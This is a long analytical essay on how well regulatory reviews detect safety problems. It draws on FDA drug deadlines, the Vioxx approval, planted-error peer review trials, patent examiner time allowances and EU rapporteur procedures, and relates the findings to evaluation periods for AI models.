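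The medical officer saw the problem, noting in the review that the available data could not settle whether rofecoxib raised the risk and adding, "A larger database will be needed". The FDA approved the drug without waiting for one. The original label "said nothing about heart attack risks", according to David Graham, an FDA safety scientist whose Senate testimony the Los Angeles Times (2004) covered.

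Merck had already enrolled the first patient in VIGOR, a larger trial of about 8,000 people, four months before the approval. The trial ended in March 2000 with five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Psaty thought this very unlikely, since even aspirin cuts heart attacks by only about a quarter, and said the FDA might not have approved the drug if it had seen these results in 1999. The label did not change until April 2002. APPROVe, a trial in people with colon polyps, finally compared rofecoxib with placebo for long enough to show a difference in cardiovascular risk, which appeared after 18 months.

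That delay matters for judging the original review, because only about 750 patients in the application had taken either of the two lower doses for more than a year. At the rates APPROVe measured, the 516 patient-years of rofecoxib in Merck's pooled analysis would have produced about six heart attacks and strokes instead of two or three. Even a careful reviewer could not have proved a risk from a gap of three cases.

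The reviewer could see that there was reason to worry and that the file was too small to settle the question. The failure was that nobody then made a large safety trial a condition of approval. The FDA gave a rather different account. Kweder (2004), then deputy director of its Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that the original database "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". That is defensible as a summary of Merck's pooled figures, but it leaves out the medical officer's doubts.

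The medical officer looks more perceptive in hindsight, though, because reviewers probably write cautious sentences about many drugs that turn out to be fine. A fair test would count those too. The evidence was easier to read after approval. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes how Ross, who had also worked on several of the safety-event counts above, pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants. By June 2001 the pooled data pointed to a 35 percent higher risk of heart attack or death, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Public Could Have Been Warned Earlier about Vioxx Hazards*. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge noted that everyone on Ross's team had consulted for plaintiffs suing the company.

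European regulators now have a formal way to record doubts that a file can't settle, like the medical officer's, and to make companies act on them. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* explains that a company must submit a risk management plan listing known risks, potential risks and important missing information, and that regulators can require it to add a risk or start a new study.

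### Planting errors on purpose

The direct way to measure detection is to put known errors into a document and count how many of them reviewers find. Every error is visible by design, so the share found is the detection rate.

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported on a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, some of whom received training. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30 percent. In a 1998 experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in one paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

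Training helped peer reviewers find slightly more errors. In Cochrane's review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures come from a single trial of 418 reviewers, apparently the BMJ one, and Cochrane has little confidence in them.

In the model above, with half the problems visible, a detection rate of 30 percent would lower the share of faulty products only from 20 percent to 17.5. But regulators should do better than that. Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and alone, for a few hours, from a manuscript without the data behind it. An FDA team has months, specialists in each discipline, patient-level data and the right to ask the company questions. But a journal reviewer can read every page of a short paper, and nobody reads all of a 100,000-page application. Someone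 who falsifies data also tries to hide it, which the experimenters had no reason to do.

No one knows whether those advantages bring the rate to 50 percent or 95 percent. The FDA and its counterparts abroad appear never to have published a planted-error test of their own reviewers. Such a test would be awkward to run, since a realistic mock application would occupy a whole team for months and the agency would be risking its reputation. A smaller version would be feasible. An agency could take the safety section of an old application, alter a few tables so that a known danger shows up only in the patient-level data, and give it to reviewers who had never worked on that drug.

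## Do deadlines make reviewers miss safety problems?

Merck's application for Vioxx reached the FDA on 23 November 1998, according to the agency's records. The drug had priority status, so the FDA aimed to decide within six months, by 23 May 1999. It approved the drug on 20 May, before anyone had answered its medical officer's question about heart risk. We can't know whether a longer review would have changed that decision. Researchers instead compare near-deadline approvals, made in the last weeks or months before the deadline, with all other approvals. If time pressure makes reviewers miss problems, the near-deadline drugs should have more problems after they go on sale.

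### Approvals pile up before the target date

Deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the agency was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Among priority drugs submitted under the user-fee law, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the target fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the sixth month had unusually few approvals.

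Standard drugs provide a neater test because their target changed from 12 months to 10 after 1997, and the peak in approvals moved with it. Under the 10-month target, the FDA approved none of the study's standard drugs in months 8 and 9, and then approvals jumped in month 10. Smaller peaks also appear about three months after each target, probably because the FDA can extend its target date by three months.

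Approvals can pile up just before a deadline without anyone rushing, for example when a team finishes its review in month 9 and its manager signs in month 10. The study also left out drugs that the FDA refused, so it can't show whether reviewers hurry refusals too.

### The first study and the FDA's reply

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, published the first safety comparison with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. KFF Health News summarised it in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The study covered 313 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Fourteen of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, compared with 7 of the other 216.

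The FDA rejected the result. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drug evaluation, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", and described the deadlines as guidelines. The agency said its records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. It released its own list of 314 drugs, which it had received from 1993 to 2004 and followed to the end of 2007.

On that list, 5 of 88 near-deadline drugs (5.7 percent) left the market for safety reasons, compared with 6 of the other 226 (2.7 percent). Ten near-deadline drugs (11.4 percent) gained a boxed warning, compared with 19 of the others (8.4 percent). The FDA tested each outcome separately and found neither difference statistically significant (p = 0.19 and p = 0.395). Chance alone would produce a withdrawal gap at least that large about 19 percent of the time.

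Four drugs had both a withdrawal and a boxed warning. If each drug is counted once, the FDA's list can be compared with the 2008 study.

| | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Near-deadline approvals | 97 | 88 |
| Later withdrawal or new boxed warning | 14 (14.4%) | 13 (14.8%) |
| Other approvals | 216 | 226 |
| Later withdrawal or new boxed warning | 7 (3.2%) | 23 (10.2%) |
| Relative risk, with 95% interval | 4.5 (1.9 to 10.7) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.7) |

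The two sides agree almost exactly about the near-deadline drugs, but among the rest, the FDA found more than three times as many with safety problems as the other side did.

The dates of the warnings may be part of the explanation. Up to the end of 2004, the FDA's list has nine drugs with safety problems in each group, which is 10.2 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 4.0 percent of the others, a relative risk of 2.6. From 2005 to 2007, 14 more of the other drugs had problems, but only four more near-deadline ones did. Eight of the 14 were psychiatric drugs, and the FDA mostly put those warnings on whole classes, such as the one about suicidal thoughts on antidepressants. A class-wide warning is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed one drug in the class. However, some near-deadline drugs also got class-wide warnings, including the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos. It would also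 be wrong to rely on the end of 2004 as a cut-off, because the reason for choosing it comes from having seen the dates.

The definition of a deadline approval also matters. The FDA counted only drugs that it approved in the last two months of their first review cycle, so every drug approved after an earlier refusal or request for more work went into the comparison group. Of the 23 comparison drugs with later trouble, 19 had needed two or three cycles. Reviewers already had reason to be wary of those drugs, and the second and third cycles had target dates of their own. The FDA was therefore partly comparing drugs that had a deadline with drugs that had both a deadline and a difficult history.

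A cleaner comparison would use only first-cycle approvals, but the FDA's table doesn't give their share of the 226. If half were first-cycle, 4 of 113, or 3.5 percent, had later trouble, and the gap would be similar to the one Carpenter found. But that comparison would be biased in the opposite direction, because drugs approved in one cycle well before the deadline are probably easy cases.

### What 11 withdrawals can settle

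Withdrawals are the least ambiguous outcome, because a change in labelling practice doesn't lead to a drug being withdrawn. In the FDA's figures, the relative risk of withdrawal after near-deadline approval is 5.7 divided by 2.7, or about 2.1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 6.8. The data are therefore consistent with near-deadline approval cutting the risk by a third or multiplying it by nearly seven.

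Moving a single drug between groups changes the relative risk substantially. Alosetron (Lotronex), a bowel drug, had a six-month target and was approved after 7.4 months. The FDA put it in the comparison group because it missed the window. If the agency had counted it as a deadline approval, on the view that a team already past its date is under pressure too, the relative risk would have been 3.0. If one of the five near-deadline withdrawals had instead been counted in the comparison group, it would have been 1.5.

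The FDA's p-value of 0.19 is no evidence that deadlines are safe. Even if deadlines doubled the risk of withdrawal, a comparison of 88 drugs with 226 would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 new drugs to detect the effect four times in five. The FDA approved 560 from 2001 through 2019, and at that pace the study would take nearly 70 years.

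The FDA approved all five of the near-deadline drugs that were later withdrawn within three days of their deadlines. It approved the painkiller valdecoxib exactly ten months after receiving the application, and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin exactly twelve months after. It approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin two days before its target, and Vioxx and the diabetes drug troglitazone three days before theirs. Carpenter warned against reading much into such cases, since nobody can say that another two months of review would have changed the outcome in any one of them.

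### Hard files also finish late

Drugs approved close to the deadline may be the difficult ones. A team can finish early when the application is clean, but if a reviewer has an unanswered question, the company sends a new analysis, someone has to check it, and the review runs to the last week. Such drugs might have more safety problems later even if reviewers worked carefully throughout.

The model of missed problems from the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how much haste alone could increase the share of approved products with a problem. In its starting case, reviewers find 60 percent of the visible problems, and 14.9 percent of approved products still have a problem. If haste halved the detection rate, that share would rise to 17.5 percent, less than a fifth more than in the starting case. If rushed reviewers found nothing, it would rise to 20 percent, about a third more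 than in the starting case.

For haste alone to double the share of approved drugs with serious safety problems, reviewers would have to catch 56 percent of all serious problems normally and none when rushed. For the share to rise 4.5-fold, the ratio in the 2008 study, they would normally have to catch 81 percent. Reviewers can only catch problems that are visible in the file, so at least 81 percent of serious problems would have to be there. The Vioxx record makes that hard to believe. An excess as large as the one in 2008 must be due in good part to the drugs being harder to review, or to chance.

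Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this in 2012 by studying 337 new drugs and adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease, the company's experience, and the year of submission. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Near-deadline drugs were somewhat more likely to lose a dosage form from the market, but that difference could easily have been chance.

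The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies an interval from about 1.5 to 32, which overlaps widely with the interval from the FDA's figures. The model also accounted for 137 disease categories, even though there were very few withdrawals.

As a second check, the same researchers matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other points in the cycle. The link between near-deadline approval and later problems mostly remained. But researchers can match drugs only on what they can measure, and the dataset had no measure of how worried the reviewers were.

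In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Reviewers use the label to set the dose and name the patients who should avoid the drug, so rushing it could plausibly cause harm. Even a team that had read the trials thoroughly could write a poor warning. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines went before an advisory committee less often than earlier drugs. Near-deadline drugs seemed to go less often still, but that result was significant in only one of two models.

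*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a study of 222 drugs by Joseph Ross's team at Yale, gives the best estimate of the size of the link. The team had 123 events to analyze because it counted safety notices as well as warnings and withdrawals, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Drugs approved near the deadline had events at 1.90 times the rate of others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

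Another figure from the same analysis makes that evidence against deadlines less clear. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had safety events at 0.46 times the rate of the rest. If lack of time were the main problem, the drugs with the shortest reviews should have had the highest rate.

The two groups even overlap. In those years the six-month clock started when the company submitted the application, so a priority drug that won approval in month 6 had a review of about 180 days and counted as near-deadline as well. The two ratios multiply to 0.87, which leaves such a drug with no excess at all. The extra trouble seems to belong mainly to longer reviews that ran up against their dates. (Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, saw the same deadline effect on warnings and withdrawals in priority and standard reviews.)

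Later work also suggests that difficult files explain later safety problems. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with reviews of more than 400 days, well past the standard target, had safety actions sooner after approval than others. The FDA researchers who tried to predict later warnings and withdrawals from facts known at approval found that the timing of approval did not help.

These studies make it likely that drugs approved in the last weeks before the deadline do worse, perhaps by a factor of two or a little less. They don't show how much of that difference the deadline causes.

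### The December rush

A better test would use time pressure unrelated to how hard the file is, and the calendar comes close to providing it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from European countries, Japan, China and South Korea. In the US, 15 percent of approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. In the other countries it was 21 percent, almost three times the average. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month.

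No law or target explains this. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, and the agencies have different review clocks. The timing of approvals before holidays supports the idea that people simply want to finish pending work. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals surged before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the US or Europe.

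To see whether the rush did harm, the researchers counted the reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies send to regulators. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20 percent more reports. The US estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from no difference to about 50 percent more. The European estimate is more certain, with an interval from 6 to 32 percent more. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month also had more reports, about 24 percent more in the US and 8 percent more in Europe.

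This excess of a fifth is about what the model above gives when rushing halves the detection rate. The match is loose, because a side-effect report is not the same as a faulty product, but the size of the effect is at least believable.

The researchers also looked at workload, using December's share of the year's approvals as a stand-in because they could not see how many applications were waiting. When that share was 9 percentage points higher, the average December drug had about 10 percent more reports in the US, and the European result was similar. This fits equally well with tired, overloaded reviewers and with managers who relax their standards to raise the total in a year with few approvals. The researchers say they can't tell the two apart without the dates on which agencies refused drugs.

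They tested several other explanations:

- Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in what they acted on in the body, and they had not been under review for longer.
- December drugs might simply be more popular, and more users means more reports. Adjusting for US sales and use did not remove the excess.
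- Companies might time weak applications to come due in a busy month. In the US data, a standard application would have to arrive in February and a priority one in June. Drugs that arrived on that schedule had no more reports than others.

The last result rules out scheming by companies, but it also counts against the main theory, that December makes reviewers careless. If that were true, drugs due for a decision in December should be less safe, since many of them would get their decision then. Instead they looked slightly safer, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Perhaps so many drugs miss their expected month that the effect is diluted. Or the drugs that end up in December may be ones that someone hesitated over earlier in the year, which would again raise the possibility that difficult files explain the safety problems.

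Counts of side-effect reports are also a crude measure, because most side effects go unreported, publicity brings in more reports, and a report records only a suspicion that the drug was to blame. But a drug approved in December has had up to 11 months less on the market to collect reports than one approved in January of the same year, which biases the counts against the finding.

Cohen and colleagues used their estimate to calculate how many deaths might be involved. About 77 drugs win approval in the US and EU each December, and a comparable drug has about 1,200 reports, so a 20 percent excess comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports. Because 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, that gives about 1,400 deaths a year, or as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. The calculation assumes that the drug caused the death in every excess report of one, so the figures are best read as a reason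 to look further. It also leaves out the patients who benefit from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that some haste could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious.

One of their two proposed remedies is to spread the work more evenly, for example by forbidding an agency to approve more than twice as many drugs in a month as its average for the previous 11. In the US this would change little, because December approvals average just under twice those of other months, so the limit would restrict approvals only in the busiest years. In the other countries, where December has almost three times the usual number, it would do so nearly every year.

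The other remedy is a "holding tank". An agency would hold drugs it approved in a rush until someone had looked at them again, say in early January. Patients would wait a few more weeks, and the second look would take some reviewer time. The agency would also get a count of the problems that second readers find, which no regulator now has. If they found almost nothing, that would be good evidence that the December rush is harmless, provided they were not simply deferring to their colleagues.

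The December pattern suggests that reviewers without a formal deadline, such as the EU's notified bodies, will work to an informal one. For the first AI files, that will probably be 2 December 2027, when the rules for biometric systems start to apply.

### Reviews measured in weeks

The FDA has been trying much shorter reviews. Martin Makary's plan to decide on selected drugs within one or two months uses national priority vouchers, which the agency introduced in 2025.

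The voucher drugs are too new to have a safety record. Even early safety events take a median of 1.8 years to appear, and these drugs have been on sale for less time than that. One early sign is that some of the first approvals came with safety conditions that companies must meet after the drugs go on sale, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *US FDA’s Speedy CNPV Approvals Come With More Postmarket Safety Strings Attached*.

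Those conditions could mean that reviewers saw open questions and did not have time to resolve them. They could also be a sensible response to questions that only wider use can settle, and Vioxx lacked a larger study after approval. Telling which is true would require comparing the voucher drugs with similar drugs from ordinary reviews and checking whether companies finish the studies they promised.

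Older fast routes offer some guidance, though they speed up approval in two different ways. Priority review shortens the review deadline without changing the evidence requirements. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before showing that patients live longer. In the model, a shorter deadline could lower the detection rate, while preliminary evidence makes fewer problems visible in the file.

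*Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*, by Moureaud, Kidd and Jones of the FDA, reviewed the five studies that had compared fast routes with ordinary approval. Every study linked at least one fast route to more frequent, earlier or more serious safety actions, and the link was most consistent for accelerated approval. In one study of cancer drugs, 7 of 23 with accelerated approval gained a new warning within two years, compared with 1 of 32 with regular approval.

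The evidence on priority review is mixed. In the study of biological drugs, those with priority review were much less likely than the rest to be withdrawn or get a serious new warning. But the FDA researchers' prediction study, which Mezher reported, linked priority review to a higher risk of boxed warnings. Moureaud and colleagues concluded that the data could not prove cause, and suggested that safety staff watch drugs approved through the fast routes more closely. Thin evidence looks like a bigger danger than a short deadline, at least when reviewers still have six months, but nobody has tested deadlines of one or two months.

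Some AI developers want a period of about that length written into law. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The FDA spends 60 days just deciding whether an application is complete enough to review. AI testing can move faster than that comparison implies, because evaluators can run thousands of tests on a model in a day, whereas the heart risk of Vioxx appeared in a trial only after 18 months of treatment.

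A more basic difference is that the FDA's clock sets a target date for a decision, which pushes reviewers to finish. The proposed waiting period is a minimum, so in principle it protects evaluators from being hurried. Whether it does so in practice depends on what happens when the period ends. If the developer may go ahead unless someone objects, day 60 or day 90 becomes a deadline for the evaluators, and a harsher one than the FDA's, since a drug stays off the market when the agency misses its date. If the developer needs a decision before going ahead, evaluators can keep pursuing unanswered questions after the period ends.

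## Do more reviewers, or more hours per file, find more problems?

An agency can shorten its reviews without reading less if it hires more people. PDUFA followed this idea by pairing the target dates with money for more reviewers. Tighter dates could make reviewers miss more problems, and extra staff could help them find more, so nobody could predict whether the law would make drugs safer.

### What the fees bought

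By 2002 the fees had paid for about 700 drug review staff, on top of the 750 Congress funded, according to *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). This was a management review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS), which includes the FDA. Fees have since become the main source of money, covering $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion cost of prescription drug review in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

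*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012, while approvals rose from about 23 a year to 45.

Those are calendar months, though, and they can include time when a file sat in a queue and nobody reviewed it. At 23 approvals a year and 26.6 months each, about 51 applications that the FDA would eventually approve were open at any one time. At 45 a year and 9.9 months each, about 37 were. These estimates are rough because they treat medians as averages and ignore refused drugs. Still, the FDA could have been spending more hours on each file even as the months fell.

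According to figures the FDA now publishes, reviewing an application for a new active ingredient or a biological drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours. That is nearly four people working full time for a year, and it costs about $890,000 at the agency's average cost per employee. Reading 100,000 pages at two minutes a page would take more than 40 percent of those hours, leaving the rest for work such as reanalyzing trials and writing the review.

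Some of the new staff time went into work other than reading files. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the growth in staff had gone largely into shortening review times and into related work such as meetings with companies. In fiscal year 2001 the FDA's drug center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies, most of them before any application arrived. The FDA estimated that a typical meeting took between 124 and 543 staff hours, so the meetings took up the full-time work of between 61 and 267 people. Some of this work probably made later files better, since the FDA used the meetings to ask for more safety testing.

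### Were drugs less safe afterwards?

The simplest way to judge the law's overall effect is to compare drugs from before and after it. According to an FDA analysis that the Inspector General quoted, companies withdrew for safety reasons 2.5 percent of the new drugs submitted in the decade before the law and 2.8 percent of those submitted in the decade after. Berndt and colleagues also found in 2005 that the share of withdrawn drugs had not changed.

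There were too few withdrawals to rule out a large change in risk. At 20-odd new chemical drugs a year, each decade had perhaps five to seven withdrawals. Numbers that small are consistent with the risk having fallen by more than half or having tripled. Later researchers who counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals did find an increase, according to a BMJ commentary by Wolfe (2014). But warnings also depend on how closely the FDA watches drugs on sale, and that changed over the same years.

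*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The analysis adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how novel it was, whether it already had a boxed warning, and when it went on sale abroad. The volume of user-fee submissions and approvals had little association with side effects after the analysis accounted for review speed. This suggests that haste is a greater danger than a heavy workload.

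Grabowski and Wang used a similar method in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted serious reactions in the year of launch and the next two years for new drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002. Drugs that were more novel had more reactions, as did drugs that reached the US before other countries or soon after. Review time made no difference once they had adjusted for these and other factors.

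Their explanation for a null result is useful because it separates the effects of the two halves of the bargain, shorter deadlines and more staff. If remaining risk is plotted against the length of review, the curve falls as reviews get longer. A shorter deadline moves the agency up the curve, towards more risk, while more staff or larger trials lower the whole curve. An agency that does both at once can end up with more risk, less risk or the same, and the final level of risk doesn't show how much each change contributed.

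The years covered may explain part of the disagreement. Olson's sample includes drugs the FDA approved before the law, when reviews were slow and the reporting system was less developed. If reporting improved while reviews sped up, drugs reviewed faster would seem more dangerous unless the adjustments removed that trend completely. The FDA reviewed nearly all of Grabowski and Wang's drugs under the new system, so they were mostly comparing quick and slow reviews within it. They also note that large trials became more common, which should make review safer, and that the US stopped waiting for other countries' experience with a drug, which should make it riskier.

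Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) examined whether patients gained overall in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety took away at most 56,000. That upper limit assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale and got their warnings late. Patients could also have gained overall even if reviewers were missing more problems.

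None of these researchers knew how many hours the FDA had spent on each drug. They used months of review instead, which depend on staffing, the deadline and the difficulty of the file.

### What reviewers said about their time

The Inspector General sent a questionnaire to all of the drug center's reviewers, and 401 of them, an estimated 47 percent, answered. Of these, 58 percent said six months was too short for a priority review, while 25 percent said ten months was too short for a standard one. Among those who had worked at the FDA for at least five years, 40 percent thought the process had become worse at allowing in-depth reviews, mostly for lack of time.

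Eighteen percent of respondents said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approving it, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. A fifth said the workplace allowed differing scientific opinions only to a small extent or not at all. The investigators also checked the records of all 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the center approved in fiscal year 2001 and found only one documented disagreement. Eadie and colleagues, using a different method, found disagreements over about a quarter of the drugs they studied, so reviewers in 2001 may have left some doubts out of the file.

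But 64 percent of the respondents were confident in the FDA's safety decisions, and reviewers told interviewers that they did not ignore key data to meet the deadlines. The Inspector General did not look for evidence of harm to patients. More than half the reviewers did not answer the survey, and it's hard to guess whether overworked reviewers would be more likely to respond, because they wanted to complain, or less likely, because they had no time.

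A survey can't settle whether more reviewers or more hours would find more problems, because reviewers don't know what they overlooked. They can say that they cut a check short, but not whether the full check would have found anything. The Inspector General recommended that the FDA go back over recent reviews to see whether staff had been able to do them in depth.

It also suggested adding a month or two to the ten-month target. The FDA has in effect done this for new active ingredients by starting their review clock after the 60-day filing check.

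Hiring more people does not help immediately, either. Half of the reviewers in one of the center's internal surveys said workload was a reason to think about leaving, and 8.4 percent of medical officers left in fiscal year 2001. Training their replacements took time away from the reviewers who stayed.

### Patent examiners with half the time

Giving the same reviewers fewer hours per file, while the files stayed equally hard, would isolate the effect of time. The US Patent Office does this routinely. Its examiners read each application, search for earlier inventions like it, and decide whether the new one deserves a patent. The office sets the hours they should spend by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14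 gets 23.4.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with themselves, so a naturally lenient examiner would not distort the result. Supervisors also assign applications roughly at random within small groups of examiners in the same field. This avoids a recurring problem in the research on drug deadlines, where the rushed files may simply be the hard ones.

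| What Frakes and Wasserman measured | Average in the data | Change between grade 7 and grade 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | up 10 to 19 points |
| Rejections on the ground that the invention was obvious, as a share of all rejections | 45% | down 5 points |
| Earlier inventions cited in the patent that the examiner had found, as a share of all those cited | 55% | down 2 to 5 points |
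| US patents that the European and Japanese offices also granted, among inventions submitted to all three | 44% | down 7 points |

Examiners with half the time searched less and granted more patents. The extra patents also look weaker, because the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application, were less likely to grant them.

Time pressure also changed which checks examiners made. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than rejecting it on any other ground, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. These rejections fell most with each promotion, while the quicker kinds did not fall. If promotion had made examiners lazier, they would have had less reason to cut back on the slowest work in particular.

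Promoted examiners get a smaller allowance of hours, but they are also more experienced and better paid, and at the top two steps they can sign off on some or all of their own decisions. However, examiners who stayed at one grade eventually granted fewer patents as their pay and experience rose, and grant rates also jumped at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may informally relax their oversight before the top two steps.

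They calculate that if every examiner had the hours a grade 7 examiner gets, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, and the share of applications refused or abandoned would rise from 32 to 46 percent. This calculation uses the larger of their estimates, and the smaller ones would give roughly half the effect.

The patent evidence may carry over only partly to drugs and AI, because the burden of proof differs. A patent examiner who can't give a reason for rejection must by law grant the patent, so running out of time favors the applicant. A drug company has to prove its case, and a reviewer with unanswered questions can in principle refuse approval. The EU AI Act falls in between, but a hurried reviewer's position under it is more like the patent examiner's, because a notified body has to justify a refusal and harmonised standards give the developer a presumption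 in its favor.

The amount of time differs even more. A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, and the FDA spends 7,849 on a new drug, about 400 times as many. Somewhere between the two, reviewers must stop finding much in an extra hour. Frakes and Wasserman show that time still matters at 10 to 45 hours per file, but their results don't show whether it matters at 7,849. Those results may be a better guide for a notified body that plans to spend a week or two on an AI file than for the FDA.

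### Senior attention before the file arrives

An agency's experts can also help before a company submits a file. Since 2012 the FDA has given breakthrough designation to drugs for serious conditions when early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Senior FDA staff then advise the company intensively on how to design its trials. Congress provided no extra money, so the agency had to take the hours from other work.

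Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, studied new drugs approved from 2006 to 2018, including 60 with the Breakthrough designation. Because Breakthrough drugs differ from others from the start, the researchers matched them to older drugs that would probably have qualified if the program had existed, based on disease area, type of drug, company type, boxed warnings and use of other fast routes. They matched ordinary drugs to older ones in the same way, then compared how each group had changed after 2012.

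The designation cut time in late-stage trials by 23 percent, but it did not shorten the FDA's own review once the researchers accounted for priority status. The gain seems to have come from the advice. In final-stage trials, it was larger for companies with less experience bringing drugs to market.

Chandra and colleagues detected no rise in side-effect reports per user for breakthrough drugs. Their data could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, but could have missed one about as large as Cohen and colleagues found for drugs approved in December. Chandra and colleagues also counted reports only in the first two to six months on sale, which is too soon for most safety events to appear.

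The advice also changed the trials. Final-stage trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Chandra and colleagues argue that such trials can be reasonable when doctors know well how the disease develops untreated, and that they may recruit patients more easily. But without a comparison group, a reviewer who sees ten heart attacks has trouble telling whether the drug or the disease caused them. More attention from senior staff could thus raise the detection rate while making fewer problems visible in the file.

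### Inspectors who come back

Extra hours may also find less when the same person keeps looking at the same company. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device factories over seven years and checked which plants later had to recall products. Poor inspection results reliably predicted recalls, but they became less reliable as an inspector gained experience of a particular plant.

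The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever the inspector had concluded. Familiarity could make inspectors trust the managers or check the same places again. The FDA might also send inspectors back to plants it already worries about, which would raise the recall rate even if the inspections were sound. The data include only 171 third visits.

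Researchers estimated that rotating inspectors would reduce device recalls by 20 percent, according to a press release on DOTmed (2017). The estimate holds only if recalls rise because inspectors become familiar with a plant. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new inspector has to learn the plant from scratch. Notified bodies see the same manufacturer's files and quality system year after year, so the finding is a reason for them to change reviewers at least occasionally.

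### Two teams for one file

When a company applies for approval to sell a drug across the EU, two teams assess the application. A committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency appoints two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, from different countries, and each works with a team of assessors from a national agency. In the standard procedure, they report by day 80, and the committee combines their concerns into one list for the company by day 120. The whole procedure has a limit of 210 days, which excludes the time the company spends answering questions.

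If two teams each find 60 percent of the visible problems, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they find 84 percent. In the model of missed problems used above for drugs, where half of all serious problems are visible, adding the second team would lower the share of approved products with a problem from 14.9 to 12.7 percent. That is a modest gain for nearly twice the work, and it would be smaller if the teams tended to miss the same problems.

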